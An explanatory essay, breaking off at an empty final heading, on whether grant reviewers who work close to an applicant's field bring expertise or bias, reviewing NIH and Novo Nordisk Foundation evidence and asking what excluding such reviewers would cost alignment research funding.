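# Expertise and Bias in Reviewers Who Work Close to the Applicant's Area, and What Excluding Them Would Cost AI Alignment

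## What is a close reviewer, and why can closeness both help and harm?

In grant peer review, a research funder asks working scientists to judge which proposals deserve its money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, allocates most of its budget this way. Its central review office handled 66,697 applications in 2024 (Reed 2026, *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*). The scientists best able to judge a proposal usually work on the same problems as the applicant, so they may also care who wins. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers on NIH panels knew more about work in their own area and also favoured it.

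Suppose a panel can fund only one of two proposals. The first applicant wants to treat brain injury in rats with bone marrow cells, and the second wants to find out how a gut bacterium resists antibiotics. Only one panel member runs a laboratory that works on cell treatments for brain injury.

In the first proposal, the applicant claims that injecting the cells into the bloodstream is the best available way to get them to the damaged tissue. A reviewer who does not know the technique has to trust this claim. One who knows the technique from other work can judge whether the injection is feasible, but not whether it is better than the methods other laboratories are trying or have abandoned, because the applicant may not mention them. A specialist in the field can judge both. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, use this kind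 of comparison to explain why knowledge of a method is no substitute for knowledge of a field.

The specialist may also have a stake in the decision. A grant to the first applicant brings money and attention to her own subject, and perhaps more readers for her papers. She may find brain injury more interesting than bacteria, which is presumably part of why she chose it. Or she may compete with the applicant and prefer that the money go to the research on bacteria.

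A *close reviewer* does research on the proposal's subject or a nearby one, and a *distant reviewer* does research in another area. Closeness depends on both the reviewer and the proposal, so the brain-injury specialist is close to the first proposal and distant from the second. Her *information advantage* is her extra accuracy in telling good proposals from bad ones in her area. *Own-field bias* is a reviewer's tendency to score work in their own area higher or lower than its quality warrants.

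An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose every proposal has a true worth between 0 and 10, and the funder wants to pay for anything above 7. A distant reviewer's estimate can be off by up to 2 points in either direction, and a close reviewer's by up to 1, with all errors in each range equally likely. Both review a proposal worth 8 and one worth 6, and recommend any they estimate to be above 7. The distant reviewer has a 75% chance of recommending the better proposal and a 25% chance of recommending the worse one. The close reviewer, if impartial, always recommends the better one and never the worse one.

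If the close reviewer adds a point of favouritism to every proposal she reads, the stronger proposal still gets through every time, but the weaker one gets through half the time, twice as often as with the distant reviewer. With only half a point of favouritism, she is no worse than the distant reviewer on the weaker proposal and still better on the stronger one. With 2 points, she recommends both every time, so her advice no longer helps the funder choose between them. The case for using close reviewers therefore depends on how large the bias is compared with the gain in accuracy, which only data can settle.

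The example also shows that a higher success rate for applicants with a specialist on the panel does not prove favouritism. The impartial close reviewer approved the good proposal more often than the distant reviewer did because she could see that it was good. To tell expertise from bias, a researcher needs some idea of how good the proposals really were, which nobody observes. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that true quality is hard to infer even after the research is done. Studies either use a stand-in, usually later publications or citations, or design the comparison so that they do not need one.

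A close reviewer could be biased in either direction, and Boudreau and colleagues list reasons for both. The reviewer may be lenient with nearby work because attention to an area improves the prospects of everyone in it, or because they prefer a particular school of thought. But they may also have a motive to mark a nearby proposal down if it could draw resources away from their own laboratory or challenge a theory they want to protect. Either bias can arise without bad faith, since interests can affect what a reviewer notices in a proposal.

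### How a panel reaches a decision

Procedures vary between funders, but much of the evidence on close reviewers comes from NIH. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes its current procedure. Each application goes to a review group (a "study section"), where at least three assigned reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. The group normally discusses only the half of its applications with the better average preliminary scores. After the discussion, every member scores the application, including those who were not assigned to it, and the average becomes its final score.

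NIH panels currently discuss only about a third of applications, a smaller share than before. NIH made the cut after the federal shutdown of late 2025 left a large backlog, and its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps the reduction in place for the round that ends in January 2027. Applications in the middle third are not discussed but can still win funding.

A close reviewer tends to have more influence than other panel members, because the official who runs the panel picks assigned reviewers for their intellectual fit with the application. Assigned reviewers give the preliminary scores. If one of three shades a score by 2 points, the preliminary average moves by two-thirds of a point, which can decide whether the panel discusses the application at all. The same change in one final vote on a panel of thirty moves the average by less than a tenth of a point.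 Assigned reviewers also speak first. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft of the 2017 article, adds that in many panels a member who wanted to vote outside the range of the initial scores had to give a reason.

Panels also mix two kinds of member. From 1992 to 2005, the years Li studied, "permanent" members served four-year terms and typically reviewed eight to ten applications per meeting, while "temporary" members came in as needed and reviewed one or two. The two groups were similar as scientists, and the same person often served in both roles at different times, but permanent members had more influence.

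Closeness probably does not affect all of a reviewer's judgements equally. Reed describes the present framework, in which reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility, then judge whether the applicant has adequate expertise and resources. Specialist knowledge helps a great deal in judging whether an experiment will work. Judging whether it is worth doing leaves more room for taste, as with an NIH reviewer Li quotes: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science."

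NIH has recently given importance more weight by telling reviewers that the importance score limits how good the overall score can be. In the first round under this rule, importance and rigor counted almost equally towards the overall score (Reed gives regression coefficients of 0.47 and 0.54), whereas in applications from 2010 to 2013 the research approach counted more than twice as much as significance. If own-field bias works mainly through judgements of importance, it can affect overall scores more now than it could when researchers collected most of the NIH evidence.

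The last step, the decision to fund, was close to mechanical in Li's period. Each NIH institute ranked its applications by score and funded them in order until the money ran out, with exceptions in fewer than four percent of cases. The worst score that still won funding was the "payline". About half of the institutes still used paylines until recently, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. NIH no longer allows them (NIH 2026), and institute directors now weigh the reviews alongside factors such as career stage, geographic balance and budget. In August 2026 NIH also proposed to stop releasing overall scores and to report only a broad category for each application. Panels would still score as before, but a difference of a tenth of a point would less often decide who gets funded. Findings from the payline years therefore come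 from a system in which the panel's judgement, and any bias in it, almost directly determined funding.

### Three kinds of tie

A reviewer who works on the same subject as the applicant has an *intellectual* tie. A *social* tie is a relationship with the applicant, such as being their co-author, department colleague, supervisor or former student. A reviewer has a *financial* tie if they stand to gain money from the grant or from the applicant's institution.

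Any of these could sway a reviewer's judgement, which is what *conflict of interest* ordinarily means. The usual remedy is *recusal*, in which the reviewer withdraws from the vote and sometimes from the discussion too. Conflict rules mostly deal with the social and financial ties. NIH, for instance, keeps recent collaborators and people with a financial stake away from an application, but generally doesn't count "working in the same scientific area" as a conflict.

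In practice the ties overlap. Former students often work on the same topics as their supervisors, and people who write papers together share a subject. When NIH removes an applicant's recent co-authors from the discussion, it therefore also removes some of the closest reviewers. Studies of intellectual closeness at NIH cover only the specialists who remain, who know the applicant's work but have not recently collaborated with the applicant. The studies' results may not hold in a field where most specialists have worked together.

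### How studies measure closeness

Researchers cannot interview thousands of reviewers about what they know, so they infer closeness from publications. They have done so in three main ways.

Li counted a reviewer as close if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the five years before the meeting. This measure picks out applicants whose work the reviewer found useful, and applicants cannot create the link by citing the reviewer. It misses specialists who know the subject but have had no reason to cite the applicant, which is likely when the applicant is new. It also partly reflects fame, because reviewers of every kind cite prominent scientists more, and Li had to design the study around that problem.

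Boudreau and colleagues compared subject keywords. Biomedical papers carry terms from a standard vocabulary, so a researcher can measure how much a proposal's terms overlap with those on a reviewer's own papers. Keywords reveal a shared subject even when the applicant and reviewer have never read each other's work. They miss differences finer than the vocabulary, and they work poorly for topics too new to have a term.

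Franzoni and colleagues used a language model to turn each proposal's title and summary into a list of numbers, did the same for the reviewer's earlier publications, and calculated how nearly the two lists point in the same direction (the "cosine similarity"). This measure is graded and does not depend on anyone's choice of keywords, so it can match two people who describe the same problem in different words. It misses whatever a reviewer knows but has not published, and it is harder for a reader to check than a citation.

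All three measure overlap in subject, not whether the reviewer agrees with the applicant. Two scientists who have spent a decade attacking each other's theory of the same disease will share keywords, write similar abstracts and cite each other constantly, so each will count as a close reviewer of the other. In a large sample, the effects of such rivalries and of friendships may partly cancel out. They may not in a small field with a few well-defined sides, where whether a close reviewer is an ally or an opponent could matter more than how close the reviewer is.

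### Alignment research and its camps

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. It is a much smaller field than biomedicine, and its researchers disagree about both what the main problem is and how to solve it. A *camp* is a group of researchers who share a view on both. The interpretability camp thinks the main problem is that nobody knows what a trained model is computing, so it tries to read the model's internal workings. The AI control camp assumes that companies will end up using models they cannot fully trust, so it designs monitoring and restrictions meant to hold even if a model works against them. The agent foundations camp doubts that either approach will work on systems far more capable than people, and wants a mathematical theory of goal-directed agents first. There are other camps, and many researchers work in more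 than one.

Suppose a funder must choose reviewers for a proposal for a new piece of agent theory, and nearly every expert has a side. A reviewer who does similar work can tell whether the mathematics is new and whether someone has already tried it, but probably also believes that the field's future depends on this sort of work. A control researcher may follow most of the argument but think the whole programme is a distraction. A mathematician from outside the field has no side and can check the proofs, but may not know whether the theorem, if true, would make any AI system safer.

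## What did the NIH data show?

NIH keeps records of who applied for its grants, who sat on each panel and what the panel decided. Li, an economist, used them to estimate own-field bias and the information advantage in the same set of decisions, which as far as she knew nobody had done before. She circulated drafts from 2011 and published the study in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* in 2017. The published article measures the quality of proposals more strictly than the 2013 draft, so some of the numbers differ.

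### A reviewer with something to gain

Li starts from a simple model, adapted from the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 work on strategic advice. In the model, a panel that funds a proposal gets the proposal's true quality, Q, and a panel that rejects it gets U, the value of the best other use of the money. U is higher than the quality of an average proposal, so a panel with no advice would reject everything.

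The panel takes advice from one reviewer, who sees an imperfect signal of Q. If the proposal is close to her own work, her signal is more precise, but she also gets a private benefit, B, if it is funded, whatever its quality. If the proposal is distant, she wants the same thing as the panel. She then recommends funding or rejection, and the panel cannot verify her advice.

A distant reviewer recommends a proposal if her best estimate of its quality is above U, while a close reviewer recommends it if her estimate is above U − B. The panel knows that the close reviewer uses a lower threshold, but it still follows her advice as long as the proposals she recommends are better on average than U.

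Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, that U is 7, and that the close reviewer sees quality exactly. With a B of 1, she recommends every proposal above 6. Those proposals average 8, so the panel should follow her recommendations, even though it will fund a few proposals it would do better to reject. With a B of 4, she recommends everything above 3, the average drops to 6.5, and the panel would do better to ignore her. The cutoff is a B of 3, where the proposals she recommends average exactly 7. Above that, the panel rejects every proposal in her area, including the excellent ones.

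Li proves that a similar threshold exists when the panel cannot tell which proposals are close to the reviewer. She used this result to test whether NIH panels had stopped listening to close reviewers. If they had, closeness would not have raised an applicant's chance of funding, and funding would have followed quality less well for close applicants than for distant ones. She found that closeness did raise the chance of funding, and that funding followed quality better for close applicants.

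### Telling bias from information

Bias and information change funding decisions in different ways. Bias raises the chance of funding by the same amount for good and bad proposals. Information raises it for good proposals and lowers it for bad ones. In this invented example, closeness adds 5 percentage points through bias, and information makes the chance of funding rise by 15 points for each step up in quality instead of 10:

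| Quality of proposal | No close reviewer | Bias only | Information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (−1) | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Average (0) | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Strong (+1) | 30% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

In the last column, a weak proposal has the same chance with a close reviewer as without one, because the two effects cancel out. Someone who looked only at weak proposals would conclude that closeness made no difference.

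The close reviewer's slope is steeper because their errors are smaller. If a reviewer's errors spread evenly up to *a* points on either side of the truth, each extra point of quality adds 1/(2a) to the chance of a recommendation, and a favouritism of B points adds B/(2a) at every level of quality. (Li's version also has a scaling factor.) In the earlier example of proposals worth 8 and 6, the distant reviewer could be off by 2 points, so a point of quality added 25 percentage points to the chance of a recommendation. The close reviewer could be off by 1 point, so a point of quality added 50 percentage points, and half a point of favouritism added another 25 to every proposal. These formulas hold only for proposals near the bar, since a chance cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

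Li estimated both effects with one regression, which in simplified notation is:

Funded = a₀ + a₁P + a₂(C × Q) + a₃Q + a₄T + applicant's record + meeting + error

"Funded" is 1 if the application's score was good enough to win funding and 0 if not. P is the number of permanent panel members who had cited the applicant, C is 1 if there was at least one, Q is the measured quality of the application, and T is the total number of reviewers, permanent or temporary, who had cited the applicant. The coefficient a₁ measures bias, since it shifts the chance of funding at every level of quality. The coefficient a₂ measures information, since it is how much more steeply the chance of funding rises with quality for close applicants. In the example above, both would be 5 percentage points. Li also adjusted for how selective each panel was, because a panel that can fund very little has to turn away good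 proposals too, which makes quality look less important than it is. This adjustment did not affect her results.

### Finding applicants who differ only in their audience

This regression was not enough because Li could not observe true quality. Reviewers cite better scientists more, so any quality her measure missed would look like an effect of closeness, which she would mistake for bias. She needed to compare applicants whose closeness to reviewers differed for reasons unrelated to their quality.

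Li's data cover 93,558 applications from 36,785 scientists between 1992 and 2005. All were for R01 grants, NIH's main grant for individual research projects, worth on average $1.7 million over three to five years. The applications went through 2,083 meetings of 250 standing panels. NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, so she had only the panel's final score and the funding decision.

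An average meeting had about 17 permanent and 12 temporary members, and about two of them had cited the average applicant. Four in ten applicants had no citing reviewer. Li compared applicants in the same meeting who had the same number of citing reviewers but a different mix of permanent and temporary ones. Suppose two applicants each have two citing reviewers. The first applicant's are both permanent members, while the second has one permanent and one temporary. Because the totals are equal, the two are probably about equally good scientists, but the first has an extra permanent member who knows the work, and permanent members have more influence on the panel.

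The comparison works only if permanent members have more influence. Li checked this with 4,909 reviewers who had served in both roles. Applicants whom these reviewers had cited won funding about 0.3 percentage points more often when the reviewer was permanent, a small difference in the expected direction.

The mix of permanent and temporary citing reviewers must also be unrelated to the applicant's quality. Applicants with one permanent citing reviewer and applicants with one temporary citing reviewer had similar records. Their papers from the previous five years had a median of 442 citations in one group and 443 in the other, compared with 172 for applicants with no citing reviewer. Quality is therefore clearly related to the number of citing reviewers, but hardly to the mix. The one exception is that applicants with two temporary citing reviewers had slightly weaker records than those with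 at least one permanent citing reviewer.

Li's method still has a weakness, because NIH officials call in temporary reviewers when the permanent members lack the right expertise or have too much work. A permanent member may already know a famous applicant's work, while the official has to find a temporary reviewer who knows a less famous applicant's work. The famous applicant might then get better scores because the proposal was better in some way that Li could not measure. Boudreau and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning reviewers to proposals at random.

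Li could not do that, so she ran a second comparison that does not depend on the two kinds of reviewer. She followed each scientist across several meetings and checked whether their applications did better when more of the reviewers had cited their work. This controls for lasting differences between scientists, but it can't rule out that someone sent in a better proposal when more reviewers knew their work.

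### Measuring the quality of proposals that NIH rejected

A study of funded grants alone could not show whether panels turned away good proposals. Li needed to measure the quality of rejected ones as well. She could do so because R01 applicants must present strong preliminary results, and they often publish those results whether or not they win the grant. (NIH runs a separate grant, the R21, for exploratory work that has not got that far.)

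Li therefore looked for papers by the same scientist that shared words with the application's title and came out within a year of the review. For example, she matched a 2001 application on traumatic brain injury and bone marrow cells to the same investigator's paper on treating brain injury in female rats with such cells. Her outcome measure is the number of citations these papers had received by 2008.

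The one-year limit matters because grant money could otherwise improve the outcome measure, making applicants who won through favouritism look deserving and leading Li to underestimate the bias. NIH usually takes four to six months after the review to release the money, and life science journals then take another three months to a year or more to publish a paper, so the grant could have contributed little to most papers that appeared within a year.

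She tested this using the different paylines of NIH's institutes, which meant that one application could be funded while another with the same score from the same meeting was rejected. Funded applications had more citations than rejected ones overall, but the gap disappeared when she compared applications with similar scores. When she counted only papers published before the review, which the grant could not have paid for, her estimates of both bias and information were nearly the same.

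### The effect of one more close reviewer

Before any adjustment, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3-percentage-point higher chance of funding, compared with an average chance of 21.4%. The figure fell to 1.5 points after Li adjusted for the applicant's publications, grant history and other characteristics, and to 0.7 points, or 3.1% of the average chance, when she also held the total number of citing reviewers constant. About four-fifths of the raw advantage therefore came from differences between the applicants.

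In the 2013 draft, Li attributes about 0.5 of these 0.7 points to bias. The standard error is 0.2 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The advantage from each close permanent member is small, but it adds up because some applicants have several on their panel and others have none.

Funding also followed quality more closely when the reviewer who knew the applicant's work was a permanent member rather than a temporary one. In the draft's units, each step up in quality added 0.67 points to the chance of funding if one temporary reviewer had cited the applicant, and 1.09 points if that reviewer was permanent. Li therefore says that a permanent member who knows the applicant's work makes the panel more than 50% more responsive to quality.

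The second comparison, which follows the same scientist across meetings, gave similar results. Each additional close reviewer of either kind added 0.7 points through bias. Panels could tell a scientist's better applications from the worse ones when a close reviewer was present, but could barely do so otherwise. This would be strong evidence for the information advantage, but the estimate is less certain than the main comparison's.

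The evidence that close reviewers are better informed about quality is also weaker outside the funding decision. Li found no clear sign that they made the panel's scores reflect quality more accurately, or that they improved the early decision about which applications to discuss. She suggests that reviewers pay the most attention to quality, and also indulge their own preferences the most, when an application is near the cutoff and their opinion could decide whether it is funded.

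### How large is the bias compared with quality?

According to the draft, the bias is equivalent to a quarter of a standard deviation of quality, so one more close permanent member helps an applicant as much as a moderate improvement in the proposal would. The figure depends on the units, which the draft uses inconsistently.

Li gives her estimates in two different units. In one passage, she treats them as effects per 100 citations. One standard deviation is 302 citations, so an increase of that size adds about 3 × 0.67 = 2 points to the chance of funding, and a bias of 0.5 points is about a quarter of that. (The standard deviation is 302 for all R01 applications and 265 for those she analysed, which gives nearly the same answer.) In the next paragraph, she gives 0.67 and 1.09 points as the effects of a whole standard deviation.

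If the estimates are per 100 citations, the effects of a standard deviation of quality are about 2.0 and 3.3 points. If quality is already in standard deviations, as stated in a note to one of the draft's robustness checks, then 0.67 and 1.09 are correct, but the bias equals the effect of about three-quarters of a standard deviation of quality instead of a quarter. The ratio of the two effects is the same in either case, so the claim about responsiveness still holds.

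The choice of units also determines whether weak applicants can do worse with a close reviewer, as the draft says they can, because the reviewer sees how weak they are. If the estimates are per 100 citations, they can't, because the applicant gains 0.5 points from bias and another 0.42 for every 100 citations, and no application has fewer than zero citations. If quality is in standard deviations, a close reviewer hurts only applications more than about 1.2 standard deviations below average.

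For the 2017 article, Li matched papers to applications more strictly. The draft had required the titles to share one word, while the article required at least four words from the application's title to appear in the paper's title or abstract. This avoids false matches, but most application titles contain only about five meaningful words. As a result, about 86% of applications had no citations by this measure, and the standard deviation fell to 51 citations.

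The published version calculates the two effects consistently. One more permanent member close to the applicant's area raises the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from bias. A one-standard-deviation improvement in quality raises the chance by 1.6 points if the applicant has one permanent citing reviewer and by 0.7 if that reviewer is temporary, so the panel is more than twice as responsive to quality when the reviewer is permanent. By this calculation, the bias raises the chance of funding about as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in quality does for an applicant with one temporary citing reviewer.

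The bias in percentage points is therefore similar in both versions, but it equates to a much larger difference in quality under the stricter measure. This is probably because the stricter measure is noisier, which makes funding seem to depend less on quality than it really does. The "quarter of a standard deviation" depends as much on the outcome measure as on the reviewers.

The published article also splits applications into four groups by quality. One version of this test covers only investigators with distinctive names, to avoid confusing two people's papers. One more close permanent member made almost no difference in the lowest-quality group (−0.2 points, well within the margin of error) but added 1.8 points in the highest-quality group. This resembles the last column of the invented table, where the two effects cancel for weak proposals and reinforce each other for strong ones. If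 close reviewers had only been biased, the weak applicants should have gained too.

These results are mostly about established scientists. The sample includes about 9,100 applications from people who had never led an NIH-funded project, but the estimates for them are too imprecise to distinguish the usual effect from no effect. Li suggests that closeness might matter less for newcomers because most of them wrote their early papers with a senior scientist, so a reviewer who cites those papers may know the senior scientist's work better than the newcomer's.

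### Are citations a fair test?

Citations reflect fame and fashion as well as quality. If the whole field overvalues well-known people, a panel that favours them will seem to be choosing better work, and Li will underestimate the bias. Her main comparison reduces this problem, since applicants cited by the same number of reviewers should be about equally well known.

Citations may also miss something that specialists can see. A close reviewer might support an unfashionable project because she rightly thinks the field undervalues it, and Li would count that as bias. Li replies that if reviewers did this, funding would follow citations less closely in their own area, but it follows them more closely. This shows that close reviewers are better at finding work that others will cite, but some of what Li calls bias could still be good judgement.

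If panels judge quality poorly to begin with, being 50% more responsive to it is not much of an improvement. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, found that better scores went with better results among more than 130,000 funded R01 grants. In Li's summary, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the applicant's record.

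However, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and colleagues found very little difference in later citations within the top 20% of grants, according to Lab Manager, a magazine for laboratory managers. Panels could tell very good proposals from those in the bottom half, but not the best from the very good. NIH makes most of its difficult choices among the very good proposals, where a reviewer who works close to the applicant's area could matter most.

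Panels differed a great deal in how closely their decisions matched later citations, which Li estimated after adjusting for the applicant's record and for luck. In the median panel, an application that was one standard deviation better had a 6.3% higher chance of funding. In a panel at the 75th percentile, it had a 13.3% higher chance. In the worst quarter to third of panels, better applications had a lower chance. Judged by citations, those panels did worse than chance, though they may have had another aim, such as supporting new investigators.

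Li estimates that without the effects of closeness, the median panel's figure would fall from 6.3% to 4.7%. This loss is real but much smaller than the difference between a median panel and a good one. Who sits on the panel, or how it works, seems to matter more than whether its members are close to the applicants.

### What the simulation tested

Li combined the two effects by estimating which grants NIH would have funded if panels had treated applicants with close permanent members like applicants without any. In the 2013 draft, she subtracted the estimated effects of both bias and information from each application's chance of funding, re-ranked the applications in each meeting, and selected the same number for funding as before.

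About 2,500 applications changed status. Since the number of grants stayed the same, about 1,250 must have lost funding and another 1,250 gained it. The new set of grants had 2.3% fewer citations, 3.3% fewer publications and 2.5% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%. In the published version, it had 3.0% fewer citations and 2.7% fewer publications.

The loss of 2 or 3% comes from replacing only about 5% of the grants. By the draft's figures, the grants that lost funding had on average about 126 more citations than the ones that replaced them, while the average funded grant had about 277. NIH spent more than $34 billion on the grants in Li's sample, so if citations were proportional to spending, the loss would be worth roughly $0.7 to $1 billion over fourteen years.

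The simulation adds little evidence to the regression, however. Li removes the part of each decision that depends on later citations, then counts later citations to see whether the decisions got worse. This test is almost bound to show a loss from removing information, so the only open question is whether removing the bias makes up for it. The draft gives no margin of error for the net effect. The simulation also counts predicted citations instead of actual ones, and the prediction depends partly on closeness. If close applicants tend to get more citations for reasons other than quality, the simulation will overstate the value of their grants.

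The bigger problem is that the close reviewers took part in the decisions Li studied. They had written critiques, answered questions and perhaps changed their colleagues' minds. Her main comparison is between applicants with a permanent specialist on the panel and applicants with a temporary one, so even the applicants with less influential support usually had someone there who knew their work. She did not observe how panels decide without any specialists.

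The loss from a real ban could be larger than 3%, because the panel would lose the knowledge of its temporary specialists as well as its permanent ones. It could also be smaller if NIH found replacements from neighbouring areas who know nearly as much and care less about the result. The study doesn't show which is more likely.

The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) overlooks this difference when it says that, by Li's estimate, the quality of funded projects would fall by about 3% if NIH excluded close reviewers. Li made a similar point in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), saying that strict conflict rules would sacrifice too much information. That is a reasonable guess from her results, but she did not measure it.

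Li's summaries of the balance have also become more cautious. In the abstract of *Information, Bias, and Efficiency in Expert Evaluation* (2012), she wrote that the benefits of information "tend to dominate", and the 2013 draft has nearly the same wording. In the published abstract, she writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. Economists usually take "weakly dominate" to mean "are at least as large as". The safest reading is that close reviewers did no net harm at NIH and probably did some good.

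The simulation also removes both the information and the bias that come with closeness. Li's estimates imply that keeping the information and removing only the bias would lead to better decisions than either the actual or the simulated ones. She told the American Economic Association that separating the two is "a much harder problem", since the same person supplies both.

### People who never apply

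All these calculations treat the applications as fixed, but bias may do harm years before any panel meets. A scientist who expects the panel to favour other fields may not apply, or may put less work into the proposal. In her interview with Kellogg Insight, Li describes a researcher who knows in advance that NIH is biased against her field or institution, and asks whether that researcher would still invest as much in doing good research.

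It may also affect who becomes a scientist. Li gave the American Economic Association the example of a college student who belongs to a minority or studies at a rural institution and is considering a career in science, but may choose something else if the field looks "very clubby". That student would never apply for a grant, so the data would not show the loss.

The measured benefit of closeness is only 2 or 3%, so a modest loss of good people or good ideas would cancel it out. Nobody knows whether the loss is that large, because Li's method compares applicants within the same meeting and can't count those who stayed away.

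## Do close reviewers predict results better at other funders?

Li had only the panels' collective scores and decisions, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science keep each reviewer's score. Researchers have used both sets of records to study which reviewers' scores best matched what applicants later achieved.

### Scores at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

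The foundation is a private funder that works mostly in medicine and gave the equivalent of more than $6.8 billion in grants between 2016 and 2023. Franzoni and colleagues analysed 5,769 proposals, funded and rejected, that it received between 2012 and 2018. Their data contain 16,636 evaluations by 72 reviewers. The tables count 4,214 by close reviewers and 12,422 by everyone else, so the total of 6,636 in one passage of the draft is a mistake.

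A programme officer sends each proposal to at least two members of a committee, who score it separately, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), before the committee meets. Members do not revise their scores after the discussion, so each score reflects what the reviewer thought before hearing from the others. Franzoni and colleagues adjusted the scores for how generous reviewers were in each funding call and sorted the adjusted scores into fifths, from best to worst.

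The researchers measured closeness by text similarity. One endocrinologist, for example, would have a similarity of 0.41 to a proposal about brain activity in neurological patients, 0.78 to one about colorectal cancer and 0.93 to one about treating pre-diabetes. They counted reviewers as close at about 0.83 or above, which covered the closest quarter of all pairings. They measured results by the number of papers that acknowledged each grant up to the end of 2023, the citations to those papers (both raw and adjusted for field and year), and the attention the papers got in the press, social media and policy documents.

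A rejected proposal has no such papers, so Franzoni and colleagues could compare scores with results only for the 2,495 evaluations of funded proposals. This can make scores look less informative than they are, because a proposal that wins despite a poor score probably has some strength that the data do not record, and it may do well as a result. To correct for this, they used a standard two-step method by the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each proposal's chance of winning from its score and other characteristics. They then related scores to results among the winners, adding a term from the first step that stands in for the unrecorded strengths.

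The correction needs a variable that affects who wins funding but not how the research turns out. The researchers chose the number of proposals the reviewer scored that month, which ranged from 1 to 189. They argue that busy reviewers give noisier scores and have little control over their workload. But workload rises with the number of applications to a call, and popular calls may attract different kinds of research. This choice of variable probably matters little, because an ordinary regression without the correction also showed that close reviewers' scores predicted results better.

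### Whose scores predicted results?

The reviewers' combined scores strongly predicted which proposals won funding but barely predicted how the research turned out. When Franzoni and colleagues separated the close reviewers from the rest, only the close reviewers' scores predicted results. According to the draft, a score one fifth worse from a close reviewer was associated with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations.

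The 63% is too high. It comes from reading the estimated effect on the logarithm of citations, −0.625, directly as a percentage. Converted properly, the effect is about 46% fewer citations (e to the power −0.625 is about 0.54). The figure for publications changes only from 20% to 18%, because the two methods give similar results for small effects.

The contrast between close reviewers and everyone else is also less sharp than the draft's abstract suggests. When the researchers treated closeness as a matter of degree, the scores of averagely close reviewers predicted results too. An appendix divides the reviewers into four groups by closeness, and the converted estimates are:

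| Closeness of reviewer | Fewer publications per fifth worse in score | Fewer citations per fifth worse in score |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant quarter | none | none |
| Second quarter | 13% | 26% |
| Third quarter | 7% | 20% |
| Closest quarter | 21% | 51% |

The closest reviewers clearly predicted results best, but only the most distant quarter seem to have had no useful information. The figures for the third quarter of reviewers are uncertain, so the dip there may not be meaningful.

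Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' did. Committees also gave more weight to close reviewers, who did know more.

### Too positive about the best proposals

A reviewer can rank proposals correctly while scoring every one a step too high, so Franzoni and colleagues also measured how far each score was from the eventual result. If a reviewer placed a proposal in the best fifth and its results fell in the third fifth, the error was two steps.

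By this measure close reviewers did worse, with an average error of 1.92 steps on citations against 1.65 for the others. Their errors were largest for proposals they put in the best fifth, where they were off by 2.20 steps and the others by 1.97. For proposals in the worst fifth, they were off by only 0.83 steps and the others by 2.10. The researchers conclude that close reviewers are accurate when they rate a proposal poorly but tend to overestimate when they rate it highly.

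Some of the error on top scores arises because the scores rank a proposal against all applicants, while the results rank it only against other winners. Most winners had good scores, but only a fifth of them can have results in the top fifth. If the results of top-scored proposals were spread evenly over the five fifths, the errors would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, averaging 2. So the distant reviewers' top scores were about as accurate as chance, and the close reviewers' were slightly worse. Close reviewers also gave a top score to 61% of the funded proposals they read, compared with 45% for the others, which raises their average error whether or not they were biased.

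This does not explain the whole gap, because close reviewers were also less accurate than others who gave the same top score. The proposals they put in the best fifth typically later received about a third fewer citations than those that distant reviewers put there. Excessive enthusiasm could reasonably explain that difference.

The evidence that close reviewers' low scores are accurate is much weaker. Among funded proposals, close reviewers gave only 14 scores in the two worst fifths, compared with 608 in the two best. Those 14 are also unusual, because the committee funded the proposal despite the close reviewer's low score. Nobody can check whether close reviewers were right about the many proposals that they scored low and the committee rejected. In the middle fifth, where there are more data, close reviewers predicted citations no more accurately than other reviewers did.

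In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed experiments on peer review and concluded that it filters out weak submissions more dependably than it ranks strong ones. This finding is about reviewers in general, not specialists.

### Why might close reviewers be too positive?

Franzoni and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Close reviewers may sincerely overestimate how much results in their own area matter compared with those in other areas. They may favour proposals that fit their expectations, some of which turn out to be wrong. Or they may deliberately promote weak proposals to bring money into their area. The data are not enough to tell which of these reasons apply, though the remedies would differ. A funder might correct for sincere overestimation by asking reviewers to compare proposals across areas, but that would do little to stop reviewers from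 deliberately promoting weak proposals.

The researchers tested whether close reviewers prefer novel projects, which might fail more often and so produce larger errors. They measured novelty from the references cited in some of the proposals and found no such preference. They also doubt that attachment to one's own subject explains the larger errors, because it should inflate negative scores as much as positive ones. This argument depends on the accuracy of the negative scores, so attachment remains a possible explanation.

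Whichever reason is right, adding more close reviewers may not help, because averaging their opinions reduces random errors but not errors they all share.

A more basic doubt is that close reviewers may have had an easier task. The foundation's officers choose reviewers for their expertise, so close and distant reviewers read different kinds of proposal. Committees are likely to include specialists in mainstream topics, and mainstream research may be easier to predict, which could make close reviewers' scores look better informed. Franzoni and colleagues compared each reviewer's scores for closer and more distant proposals, which removes lasting differences between reviewers but not differences between the proposals. They acknowledge that their estimates are correlational.

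### A randomised test

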